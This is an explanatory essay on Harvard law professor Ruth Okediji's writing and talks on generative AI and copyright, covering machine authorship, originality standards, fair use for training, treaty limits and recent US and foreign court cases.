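# Ruth Okediji on generative AI and copyright

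## Okediji's work on copyright and the rules that generative AI tests

Ruth L. Okediji is a professor at Harvard Law School who works on copyright and the treaties that extend it across borders. Copyright gives the maker of a book, song or computer program control over who may copy it. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or code in response to a request) strains that control in two ways. Developers build the systems by running software over huge collections of other people's works, often without asking, and the systems then produce material that can compete with those works and has no obvious human author. Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* reports more than 70 infringement suits against AI companies. In October 2026, *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) reported that publishers and creators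 were still suing across the United States.

Okediji came to copyright through trade and development. She grew up between Nigeria and New York, earned her doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the faculty there in 2017. According to her Harvard Law School faculty page, *Ruth Okediji*, she now holds the Jeremiah Smith, Jr. chair and co-directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard's research centre on technology and law. Since her student days she has asked what intellectual property law does for people in poor countries. Harvard Law School's *Okediji appointed director of Center for African Studies* traces this interest to her teachers at Harvard. She told Bolotnikova, in *Ruth Okediji, intellectual property law expert*, that copyright developed alongside the printing press and often fails to capture the art and poetry of indigenous peoples.

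### What she has written and said

Her one long treatment of AI and copyright dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Most of what follows it is talk, and some of the talk is other people's. In date order:

- August 2018: a paper of more than forty pages, Okediji's *Creative Markets and Copyright in the Fourth Industrial Era* (2018), for the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development, a Geneva policy institute. She is the sole author and argues in her own name, so it is the firmest evidence of her views. Its subjects include machine authorship, the resale of digital goods and fair use.
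- 10 October 2019: a public lecture, American University Washington College of Law's *The Unfinished Business of Copyright Limitations and Exceptions* (2019). Her subject was copyright's exceptions in general, and she argued that exceptions alone cannot cure the system's excesses.
- 18 April 2023: an online conversation with the Canadian law professors Michael Geist and Faith Majekolagbe on text and data mining, the computer analysis of large bodies of works to extract patterns or information. The announcement, the Berkman Klein Center's *Copyright, Text Mining and AI Training*, is evidence of the topic only. The organisers wrote it before anyone had spoken.
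- 30 October 2023: the Rappaport Forum at Harvard, a debate on generative AI between Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley and Justin Hughes of Loyola Law School. Okediji moderated. The news account by Harvard Law School gives her questions and the panellists' opinions, which are not hers.
- 6–8 November 2024: a conference on intellectual property in Africa, which she convened. Lari-Williams, Adeyemi and Adediji, in *A Report on the Intellectual Property in Africa Conference, Harvard Law School*, summarise her opening remarks, in which she pressed African scholars to do original research on local problems. Other people led the session on AI.
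- 12 February 2025: a public lecture in Hong Kong on whether people or machines will be in control. The abstract, HKU's *GOD and AI* (2025), has nothing in it about copyright.
- 22 October 2025: an online conversation for the Harvard Law School Library on African representation in AI data. The notice, Harvard Law School's *Pathways for Diverse Data in AI* (2025), lists Amanda Watson as moderator, while Harvard Law School's undated write-up, also titled *Pathways for Diverse Data in AI*, has Greg Leppert, who runs the library's Institutional Data Initiative. Title and host match, so this was presumably one event with a late change of chair. The write-up quotes her at some length.

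Okediji has no known court briefs or government submissions on generative AI, and no known statements on it from 2026. The list is probably incomplete, because she teaches courses on AI and advises governments, and little of that work is publicly documented.

A Harvard Kennedy School page credits the description of the Rappaport Forum event to Okediji (2023) and a co-author called Jeremiah Smith. This looks like a cataloguing error, since Jeremiah Smith is the name on her professorship. The description is a useful list of legal questions, but it is safer to treat it as the organisers' text than to quote it as hers.

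### What copyright covers

In the United States, section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. Reproduction matters most for AI. Someone who copies a whole novel onto a hard disk has reproduced it and needs the owner's permission or an exception, even if nobody else opens the file and no money changes hands. The author acquires the right by writing the book down, without having to register it, and for a modern American novel the right generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

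Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may write about a boy at a school for wizards, but the sentences of a particular book, and the details of its plot and characters, belong to the copyright owner. There are many levels of detail between a bare idea and the exact words, and the American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary and nobody ever could. In 2018 Okediji gave a conventional account of copyright's purpose, which is to balance a public stock of ideas that everyone can draw on against a temporary monopoly that lets creators recover what they invested. She added that digital technology had weakened the justification for the monopoly.

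Copyright requires originality, the minimum creative contribution that the law demands of a work. The American minimum is low, though in 1991 the Supreme Court denied protection to an alphabetical telephone directory because compiling it had involved labour but no creative choice. European Union courts require a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. Okediji observed that countries have done little to harmonise this standard, and that common-law countries such as the United States tend to require less originality than civil-law countries such as those of continental Europe. A machine-produced picture or story could therefore qualify for copyright in one country but not in another.

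### Exceptions, and the treaties that limit them

Every copyright system permits some uses without the owner's consent, under rules that lawyers call limitations and exceptions. The American one that matters for AI is fair use. In section 107, Congress told courts to weigh four factors case by case, rather than giving them a closed list of permitted acts. The factors are the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; the amount taken; and the effect on the work's market or value. If a company copies a whole novel to build a language model, the second and third factors at first seem to favour the novelist, because fiction is central to what copyright protects and the company took all of it. But courts do excuse complete copying where a legitimate purpose requires it, so much of the argument is about the purpose of the copying and the harm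 to the market.

Elsewhere, a developer usually has to find a specific rule that fits. The law firm Slaughter and May describes two European Union exceptions for text and data mining. One is for research organisations and cultural institutions doing scientific research. Anyone, including companies, can use the other unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. Many countries that inherited British law have fair dealing, which covers only listed purposes, such as private study, criticism or news reporting.

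Much of Okediji's policy work concerns Africa, where copyright law gives developers less room. *The Role of Copyright Law in Text and Data Mining Research*, by the Nairobi research centre CIPIT, explains that most of the continent's copyright laws contain closed lists of exceptions, none of which deals specifically with text and data mining. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, wanted to use texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, but the site's copyright notice forbade text and data mining. CIPIT asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and the owners refused. According to Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries, a non-profit organisation, a researcher in the United States might reasonably have relied on fair use after the refusal. A researcher in Kenya would have had a narrower fair dealing exception, and one in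 Ghana would have had neither.

Two treaties limit how governments can fix this by statute. The Berne Convention of 1886 and TRIPS, the 1994 agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), set minimum protections for authors, which members may exceed. Both treaties also restrict exceptions through the three-step test. Berne applies it to the right of reproduction, and Article 13 of TRIPS extends it to a copyright owner's exclusive rights generally. To pass, an exception must be confined to "certain special cases," must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

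In 2000 a WTO panel applied the test to an American rule that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It found against the rule, in part because the rule covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. It is similarly unclear whether an AI training exception that lets any company copy any work for any kind of model is still a special case, and whether licensing is now part of a book's normal exploitation if publishers have begun to sell training licences. Bosher (2023), in a policy brief for the British debate, concluded that a broad data mining exception would breach international law. That reading is reasonable but far from settled. Japan and Singapore have both enacted exceptions wide enough to cover commercial training, and no WTO panel has ruled on either.

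Okediji sees the treaties as a large part of the problem. She argued in 2018 that TRIPS had widened the technological gap between rich and poor countries and moved wealth towards net exporters of technology.

### One novel, from collection to output

Suppose a novelist published a book in 2005 and still owns the copyright. A company that wants the text for a language model can buy a copy and scan it, pay the publisher for a file, copy it from a website where a fan posted it, or download it from a pirate library. Each route involves making a copy, so the first legal question is whether the company needed permission to make it, and whether the answer depends on where the text came from. At the 2023 forum, Hughes pointed to Books3, a training collection that drew on nearly 200,000 pirated works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz*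 case after facing liability for downloading millions of pirated works. Harvard Magazine describes it as the largest known copyright settlement. *Global Divergence in AI Copyright Liability* (Inniss, 2025) describes the American position after that case and a parallel one against Meta as "conditional fair use", meaning that training can qualify as fair use but a developer may still be liable for using an illicit source.

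The next step is training. A program cuts the novel and the rest of the collection into short pieces of text, and the model predicts each piece from those before it. Software compares each prediction with the actual text, then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model so that the next prediction will be slightly better. This process creates working copies, and the company may keep the whole collection afterwards. The second question is whether an exception covers copying for this purpose. The third is whether the finished model contains a copy of the novel in the legal sense, since it holds no file of the novel but can sometimes reproduce long passages of a famous book. If it does contain a copy, distributing the model might mean distributing the book.

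Then a user types a request. If the reply repeats a chapter word for word, it clearly copies the novelist's expression, and a court would have to divide responsibility between the company and the user. A detailed summary or an outline for a sequel is harder to judge, because it falls somewhere on Learned Hand's slope between idea and expression. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims of this sort in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*. The law professor Matthew Sag discussed the decision under a title asking whether a "copyright winter" was coming for Wikipedia. Copyright has traditionally not protected style, which would leave users free to request a new story in the novelist's manner. The organisers of the 2023 forum asked, among other things, whether generative AI would change that.

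It is also unclear whether the new story belongs to the user, the company, or nobody. Rebecca Tushnet, a colleague of Okediji's at Harvard, argues in Harvard Law Today's *Copyright law 'struggling' to parse AI's ascendancy* (2026) that putting off legal decisions about machine-assisted works for nearly 250 years has made this question harder to answer.

Copyright is easier to apply to a novel, which has a named author and a fixed text, than to an epic that storytellers have passed down by voice. American copyright begins only when somebody records a work or writes it down. A visitor who records the epic may therefore hold the only right that a court will readily enforce, the right in the recording. The community that kept the epic alive may have no claim against a company that trains an AI model on it. Okediji had material like this in mind in the 2025 library conversation, when she said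 that most of the world "is not actually a literary culture".

Some of these disputes resemble those from the early years of the web. Search engines copied whole pages without permission in order to index them, and Okediji's 2018 paper credited fair use and similar exceptions with making image search and linking possible. But unlike a search engine, which sends readers to a novel, a language model can write something for them to read instead. On 30 October 2023, Okediji began by asking Samuelson and Hughes, "What is new about AI with respect to copyright?" and why it was not simply another wave of what the internet had already brought.

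## Whether machine-made works can have an author or an owner

Copyright doctrine assumes that people create the works it protects. Okediji argued in 2018 that this assumption explains why the bar for originality is so low, above all in the United States. Almost anything a person writes or draws without copying will show some trace of choice. Software that writes and paints challenges that assumption. Her examples are modest by today's standards. Raymond Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet could assist a poet or write verse by itself, and a 3D printer produced *The Next Rembrandt* after a computer had learned patterns from Rembrandt's paintings. Courts still face the questions she drew from them about who could be the author of such a work and whether it is original enough for copyright protection.

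### Three candidates for one picture

Okediji looked to the programmer, the user and possibly the software for the creative part of a machine's output. Suppose a user types "a red fishing boat in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator and keeps the first picture that appears.

The software determined most of what makes this picture different from other pictures of boats, but Okediji rejected software as an author, at least for machines "as they exist today". She argued that somebody has to be able to license the picture, sue over it and answer for it, which a program cannot do, and that investors in creative industries want predictable rules. Her most important reason was that a program needs no incentive to make anything. Most of the authorities she collected supported her view. An Australian court had refused protection for material that a computer generated without a human author,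 and the US Copyright Office registered only works by human beings. However, she noted that in 1997 an American appeals court, in a dispute over a book that its followers attributed to celestial beings, remarked that the copyright statute does not expressly require a human author.

American courts in the 1980s gave the makers of video games copyright in what appeared on the screen, and Okediji acknowledged that a similar rule giving AI programmers copyright in the output would be analytically neat. She objected that it ignores how much happens between the writing of the code and the final image, including what the user does. The objection is stronger for today's generators, because a game's designers drew the spaceships that the player sees, whereas nobody at the company behind the image generator drew the boat in the picture. She also cited Samuelson, who argued in 1986 that programmers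 should own output only when it contains recognisable blocks of expression from their program.

Okediji thought it "far more logical" to give rights to the user than to the programmer, to the extent that the user is responsible for the creative content. The man who typed the nine-word request was responsible for little of it. He chose the subject, the weather and the medium, which are closer to ideas than to expression, but not the angle of the hull or the shape of the waves.

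If none of the three qualifies, the picture has no owner. Joseph Fishman of Fordham Law School considers this the usual result in the United States. "In most scenarios, nobody owns the final product," he told Williamson (2026), in *AI and Copyright*. The man may sell mugs printed with his boat, but he cannot stop a rival from doing the same. An ownerless work is also not necessarily safe to use. Fishman warned that a business whose AI-made jingle closely resembles an existing song could be liable even if nobody there had noticed the resemblance.

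Okediji considered two ways to give such works an owner without treating software as a person. The first was an analogy with the American work-made-for-hire doctrine, which regards an employer as the author of what employees create at work. The programmer could be treated as the employer and the program as the employee. The second was a statutory rule like those in Britain, New Zealand and Ireland. As she described them in 2018, these rules give copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". She called this a precedent for giving rights to programmers, but the wording fits users about as well, since a company that builds an image generator and a person who uses it to make a picture have both made such arrangements. The British government has since consulted on abolishing its rule.

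Okediji came closest to choosing an answer when she wrote that the work-made-for-hire doctrine might solve at least some of the authorship questions.

### One picture in several countries

The Berne Convention does not define originality, and neither does the WIPO Copyright Treaty, a 1996 agreement that adapted Berne to digital works. Governments and courts have written their own tests. Okediji reported that France looks for an imprint of the author's personality, while Britain traditionally accepted an author's skill, judgement or labour. Canada's Supreme Court took a middle position in 2004, requiring an exercise of skill and judgement.

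Okediji remarks that countries have done little to harmonise originality, which seems to conflict with the body of her paper, where most of them converge on a low threshold. The two claims are compatible because the remaining differences seldom matter for human work. Even a holiday snapshot qualifies nearly everywhere. The differences matter much more for the fishing boat. A French court would look for the imprint of a personality and find hardly any, while a British court applying the rule on computer-generated works might recognise an owner without finding a human author. The man could then have a right to stop copies in Britain but not in France.

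Okediji feared that firms would place their AI-generated works wherever the rules were most favourable, in a global "race to the bottom". This is less likely than it sounds, because courts generally apply their own country's standard to copying within its borders, wherever the producer operates. An Irish company, for example, cannot rely on Irish protection in the United States. The more ordinary, practical problem is that a publisher selling the same picture in twenty countries may not know in which of them it can stop others from copying it.

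She described this framework without endorsing it, and called the international approach to originality equivocal. She also surveyed two theories of creativity without adopting either. On the romantic view, creativity requires human consciousness. She illustrated this view with Ada Lovelace's statement that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. On the rival view, human brains follow rules too, so people and computers differ only in degree.

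Okediji set aside the philosophical question and argued that lawmakers must not recognise machine creativity for copyright purposes until scientists agree that machines respond to the incentives copyright offers. This condition tests whether copyright would be useful rather than whether machines are creative, since something could respond to money without being creative. She also suggested that the law might require more originality from AI-created works than from human ones, but did not say how much more. She thought it too early to tell whether copyright doctrine would grow stronger or weaker.

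### Who needs the incentive

Okediji's condition follows from the economic argument for copyright, which is that creators need a way to recover what they invested. An image generator will produce another picture of a boat whether or not the law protected the last one. She concluded that algorithmic works "hardly need" the incentives that human authors need.

She then asked whether strong incentives, combined with minimal requirements for protection, might lead to surplus production in a world of machine creators. She did not specify the harm, but one possibility is that a firm could generate millions of pictures for very little money, hold rights in all of them for decades, and demand payment from illustrators whose work happened to look similar. Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and experimental musician, argues in his 2025 article *The AI Authorship Distraction* that if authors can hold exclusive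 rights over works they produce in bulk, courts will have to reconsider how they decide that one work is too similar to another.

Withholding those rights would not stop bulk production, however. AI videos and songs already fill social media, and many who share them believe they hold no copyright in them. Her question works better as a warning against granting millions of rights for little effort than as a plan for limiting the number of works.

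The obvious reply to the incentive argument is that people and companies pay for the computing, write the prompts and sift the results, and they respond to incentives. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) records this argument from some commenters, who said that protecting AI output would encourage more works and so benefit the public. Others said that a flood of such output would weaken the incentives for humans to create.

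Okediji partly anticipated the reply. She wrote that if only programmers or users respond to copyright's incentive, the question of the machine's own rights can wait. She also suggested looking further up the supply chain, at what AI developers need. Her argument therefore rules out the software as an owner but leaves open the claims of users and companies, which depend on whether they would produce less without copyright.

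Some evidence suggests that many people would use AI to make works even without copyright protection. According to Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, although American copyright in such code is doubtful. He also observes that many AI artists do not care about copyright because they want attention. Software is an imperfect test because a company can keep its code secret, run it on its own servers or bind customers by contract, while a freelance illustrator who sells finished pictures can do little of that.

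Copyright can also influence whether firms use people or machines. Fishman argues, in Williamson, that if copyright covers only human work, record labels and publishers have strong reasons to keep relying on human labour. This seems a better defence of the human-author rule than the claim that machines need no encouragement, because firms do respond to incentives, and the rule gives them one to use human work.

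### What American law has settled since 2018

American courts have answered one of her questions by requiring a copyrighted work to have a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district judge upheld the refusal in 2023, partly for the reason Okediji had given, that non-human actors don't need exclusive rights as an incentive. The federal appeals court in Washington affirmed the decision in 2025, holding that an eligible work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

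The appeals court also rejected Thaler's argument from the work-made-for-hire doctrine. It reasoned that an employer can count as the author of a work only if a human created it. That is a serious setback, at least without new legislation, for the solution Okediji had thought promising.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that it gave no reasons. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but the justices have not ruled on the question and could take it up in a later case. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* was also narrow. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked on its own, and the appeals court would not consider his late argument that he was the author. The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute to be an author.

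The US Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, and about half dealt with whether machine-made works can be copyrighted. In 2025 it concluded that existing law was adequate. Under that law, an author who uses AI as an aid keeps copyright, and human expression that remains perceptible in the output belongs to the person who contributed it. No one owns purely machine-made material. The Office also concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to be the authors of the output, at least with the tools then generally available.

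The Office had already applied this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel that Kristina Kashtanova illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. It accepted the parts she had made herself and refused the individual images, because she could not predict what Midjourney would produce. The man with the fishing boat would own nothing under this rule, though if he painted a crew onto the deck by hand, he could own the copyright in that addition.

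Jason Allen is testing the rule on prompts in court. He sued after the Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney image that had won him a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The title of Brooks (2026), *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, refers to the number of prompts he used. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his use of AI to using a camera, and that the Office told the court in January 2026 that he was claiming expression Midjourney had created.

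Okediji recalled that opponents of copyright in photographs argued in the 1880s that a photograph was a mere mechanical reproduction, and the Supreme Court rejected their argument. Unlike a photographer, who sees the scene before pressing the shutter, Allen could not see an image in advance, although he saw each result before he asked for the next. His challenge was still pending in mid-October 2026, when Williamson described the Office's position.

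### A Chinese court's answer

Allen might have had a better chance in a Beijing court. In *Li v. Liu*, which Cooper describes, the Beijing Internet Court considered a picture of a woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li's prompt specified her hair, clothes, camera lens and lighting, and an even longer list named faults to avoid. Li then adjusted the settings and regenerated the picture three more times. The court found that the result reflected Li's "intellectual investment" and personal expression, and it recognised copyright in the picture. Cooper puts China at the permissive end of the spectrum but adds that the threshold remains unclear because Li's prompt was so detailed. A nine-word prompt about a fishing boat might not qualify there either.

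India's Copyright Office rejected an application that named DABUS, another of Thaler's systems, as the author, after Thaler refused to amend the form. But the office accepted that AI-generated work can have copyright, according to Thyagarajan in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. India's statute, like Britain's, has a rule for computer-generated works. It treats the person who causes such a work to be created as its author.

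### Whether anyone can police the line

A rule that protects only the human part of a work depends on somebody knowing which part that is. Cooper thinks nobody can know this reliably. A musician can whistle a solo and have software turn it into a guitar, accept a bass line that a program suggests, or request a whole song in one sentence. "Made with AI" would be true of all three. Artists who work on a piece for years will not remember every use of a tool, and an outsider cannot reconstruct it from the finished recording. Artists who answer honestly may also lose some rights, which gives them a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Cooper notes that Samuelson foresaw this difficulty in 1986.

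The American cases give him some support. Thaler lost because he insisted on naming the machine as the author. If he had put his own name on the form, the Copyright Office might well have registered the picture. It initially registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, and reopened the file only after learning from social media that Kashtanova had used Midjourney.

By 2026 the same problem had reached software. Guadamuz cites one estimate that AI writes about half of all new code. Lee points out in *Vibe Coding Authorship* that applicants for registration must disclaim any AI-generated element, which is hard when an engineer and an AI tool have repeatedly rewritten each other's code. Lee argues that courts should recognise people as authors when they make an original selection and arrangement of a program's parts, for instance in how they structure its modules. That would protect the structure, but a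 competitor could probably still reuse individual pieces of code.

Cooper would go further and drop the inquiry whenever something is plainly an original literary or artistic work and nobody is confused about its stated author. The man would then have full rights in his boat, but a firm that generated a million boats could have full rights in all of them, which Okediji warned against when she asked about surplus production. Proof is also less unusually difficult than Cooper suggests. Courts already use drafts, dates and testimony to decide whether a songwriter copied a tune or arrived at it independently, and they only have to do so for the few works in dispute. Li could show the Beijing court the prompts and settings. Cooper replies, fairly, that artists should not lose their rights because they kept poor records, though some already lose cases for that reason.

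His objection is stronger against Okediji's own suggestion of a higher originality standard for AI-created works. To apply that standard, a court would first have to find out which works were created by AI, and artists would have another reason not to disclose this.

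## Whether training on copyrighted works needs permission

Okediji has not said in any known source whether training an AI model on copyrighted works is fair use. She came closest in one paragraph of her 2018 paper, where she thought American courts might allow it and worried about the consequences of either ruling. The paragraph is part of a long defence of fair use, so she was not writing as an opponent of unlicensed copying.

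### Why she defends fair use

Okediji valued fair use because it had made digital businesses such as image search possible. She cited a photographer's suit against Arriba Soft, a search engine that had copied his pictures and displayed them as thumbnails. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the copying was fair use because the thumbnails helped people find information and were too small and low in resolution to replace the originals. The same court later applied this reasoning to Google's image search.

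Computers make some exception of this kind hard to avoid. In 1993 an American appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a copy of it. On that view, anyone who opens a file copies it, and Okediji warned that the average user could become "a serial infringer". She was also interested in exceptions for education, and discussed a 2016 ruling in which the Delhi High Court let a copy shop photocopy textbook chapters for students, over the objections of three large international publishers.

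Of the several justifications for fair use that Okediji surveyed, the market-failure theory bears directly on AI. It holds that a court should excuse copying when a licence would cost too much to negotiate, the use is valuable to society, and the owner's main market is not at undue risk. A developer that trains on a billion web pages could hardly negotiate with every author. The theory offers less support to a developer that copies a newspaper's archive while the newspaper is selling licences to rival developers.

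### Her dilemma over training

Okediji observed that developers typically copied training data without permission, and that much of it came from ordinary internet users. She argued that if fair use covers this copying, wealth could move from those users to the corporations "training their AI replacements". She also argued that copyright will seriously obstruct a promising technology if fair use does not excuse machine learning "for expressive purposes", such as writing prose or making pictures.

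Okediji doubted that the "binary structure" of fair use could deal with training on copyrighted works. A court can find the copying fair, and therefore free, or find it infringing, but it cannot find fair use and also order a small payment to the copyright owner. If training is fair use, a developer can copy ten years of posts from a woman's free recipe blog without paying her, and its chatbot can then answer the questions that used to bring her readers. If training is infringement, she can refuse permission, but so can millions of others, and perhaps only companies that can afford to license large archives will be able to build a good model.

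Okediji saw one possible advantage for people like the blogger. Copyright makes them authors, and their exclusive rights might give them some leverage against large platforms. She did not explain how millions of people with small claims would use that leverage.

Okediji drew most of this analysis from a 2017 article by Benjamin Sobel, who had also helped with the research for her paper. She presented his dilemma as her own view, but one paragraph that relies so heavily on another scholar is weak evidence that she held a settled position on generative AI.

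### Contracts, digital locks and automated filters

Okediji also worried that private companies could take away what fair use gives. She described contract rules steadily displacing copyright rules. Publishers increasingly license digital works instead of selling them. The owner of a paperback may resell it, but e-book licenses often forbid resale. In 2013 a federal court ruled against ReDigi, a website for reselling music files bought on iTunes, because moving a file from seller to buyer made a new copy.

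American law also forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a work, even if their use of the work would not infringe copyright. Okediji objected that this rule let companies design locks that prevent fair use and obstruct useful work such as security research. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has let some university researchers break such locks for text and data mining, but it does not cover commercial AI developers.

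Her third example was Content ID, the software YouTube uses to compare uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted material. When it finds a match, the claimant can block the video or take its advertising revenue. If the uploader appeals, the claimant reviews the appeal, so a parody that a court would allow may be blocked without a court considering it.

Some of the companies that run these systems had grown by relying on copyright exceptions. Okediji warned that firms that had made "tremendous gains" this way were now essential arbiters of how people make and trade creative work. Her warning is also a reason for caution about fair use for AI developers, because a company that trains freely on other people's work today may later set the terms on which those people reach an audience.

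In her October 2019 lecture, Okediji explained why she thought exceptions alone could not cure copyright's excesses. According to the copyright policy site Infojustice, she said that exceptions tend to be reactive, with lawmakers creating a new right, then adding an exception and justifying it in terms of economic incentives. This leaves out creativity that has no market, and it puts libraries and museums "on the same side of the ledger as economic incentives". She also warned against exceptions that follow one pattern everywhere. "We need a copyright system that is not just for markets," she said. The account doesn't mention AI, but her criticism would apply to a training exception justified only as a way to help the AI industry grow.

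### The debate she moderated in 2023

At the Rappaport Forum in October 2023, Okediji asked whether copyright owners should be able to sue over copying for training. The two panellists, Hughes and Samuelson, answered the question.

Hughes argued that building large language models involves copying that violates section 106. He cited the pirated books in Books3 and the making of image datasets, in which workers annotate pictures so that a model can use them, producing another copy. He believed all the major companies keep their training sets. Harvard Law School reports that he was wary of the common argument that training is a "non-expressive" use, which extracts information from a work without using it for its expression. He complained that people say AI "learns" and "remembers" as though it were human, and said that if it really does learn, training may be "quasi-expressive."

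Samuelson replied that courts had generally been friendly to copying done to extract information, especially when the result served the public. A novelist writes a book to sell to readers, whereas a developer copies it to find statistical patterns for a productivity tool. She expected pirated libraries to be one of the harder issues. She also doubted that judges would want to declare 180 million ChatGPT users infringers, and recalled that the Supreme Court had sided with Sony in 1984 when film companies challenged home video recording. Hughes answered that courts had shut down Napster, a music-sharing service that also had millions of users.

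Hughes made the better argument in that last exchange, because Napster was popular and still lost in court. Samuelson's stronger argument was about purpose, and courts have since been receptive to it.

Okediji had discussed text and data mining with Geist and Majekolagbe that April. The Berkman Klein Center advertised a conversation about developments "notably in Canada and African countries" and planned to record it, but no recording or account of what she said is known. The closest written evidence of her views on Canada is her 2018 paper, in which she described a 2004 Supreme Court decision as adding substantial flexibility to Canadian fair dealing but did not discuss data mining there.

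### Two California rulings

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within two days of each other that training on books was fair use on the facts before them. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both considered the training highly transformative, meaning that the companies used the books for a very different purpose from the authors'. Samuelson had made much the same argument at the forum.

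The judges disagreed about market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint with an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a language model lets one person produce books in bulk. According to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta*, he reasoned that AI-generated thrillers or gardening guides could take readers from human authors even without copying any of their sentences. He called this harm "market dilution" and thought training without permission would be illegal in most cases.

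The thirteen authors suing Meta still lost. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and had no expert evidence of it, while Meta produced data showing no effect on sales of their books. Future plaintiffs would have to show that a particular model produces competing books, that these sell in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' own. They would also have to show that the model competes so well because it trained on their expression rather than on older books that anyone may copy. That looks very difficult to prove when a model has trained on millions of books.

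Chhabria rejected the argument that losing a fee for AI training counts as market harm, which would have made harm easy to prove. The argument is circular, because the author is entitled to the fee only if training requires permission. In a pre-publication report in May 2025, however, the US Copyright Office treated lost licensing opportunities as evidence against fair use where a market for training licences was emerging.

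The judges also differed over pirated copies. Alsup treated training and building a permanent library as separate uses. Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but fair use did not excuse filling a library with pirated files. LSE's *Dr Luke McDonagh quoted in Fortune Magazine on AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that Alsup left the pirated copies for a separate trial, which the later settlement made unnecessary. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were used for, and did not treat the pirate source as decisive. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them.

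Market dilution resembles Okediji's fear that AI would replace the people whose work trained it. But the recipe blogger, unlike a professional novelist, has no sales figures to show a court. The theory therefore does little for the ordinary internet users she had in mind, or for the creativity without markets she described in 2019.

Copyright has given those users little leverage against platforms so far. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and give the site a non-exclusive licence, so Reddit would struggle to sue an AI developer for infringement. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract instead, alleging that the company's software had made more than 100,000 automated requests after Anthropic said it had stopped collecting from the site. According to Mass Law Blog, Reddit already had licensing deals with OpenAI, Google and others, reportedly worth tens of millions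 of dollars a year. If Reddit wins, developers may have to pay for the posts, but Reddit will keep the money unless it chooses to share it. This is close to what Okediji feared when she wrote about contracts displacing copyright.

### The appeals court and the OpenAI litigation

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court considered AI training and fair use for the first time, and the developer, Ross Intelligence, lost. Ross had built a rival to the legal research tool Westlaw using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of legal points. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting headnotes at all. The objection is based on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

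Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling threatens companies well beyond legal research. But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed directly with the company whose material it used. A newspaper can make a similar complaint about a chatbot that answers questions about the news, but a novelist can't say the same of a coding assistant trained partly on their book, because the two don't compete.

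The next major decision is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Since April 2025 he has handled about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, and the publishers say the companies copied without a licence to build competing products. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November.

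The US government supports the fair use defence, as do Okediji's colleague Rebecca Tushnet and Greg Leppert, who discussed AI data with Okediji in 2025. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists Tushnet and Leppert among the filers OpenAI quoted. The list also includes Matthew Sag, although Hendrix records that his brief supported neither side. Samuelson's brief also supported neither side, so her remarks at the 2023 forum are a poor guide to what she wants Stein to decide.

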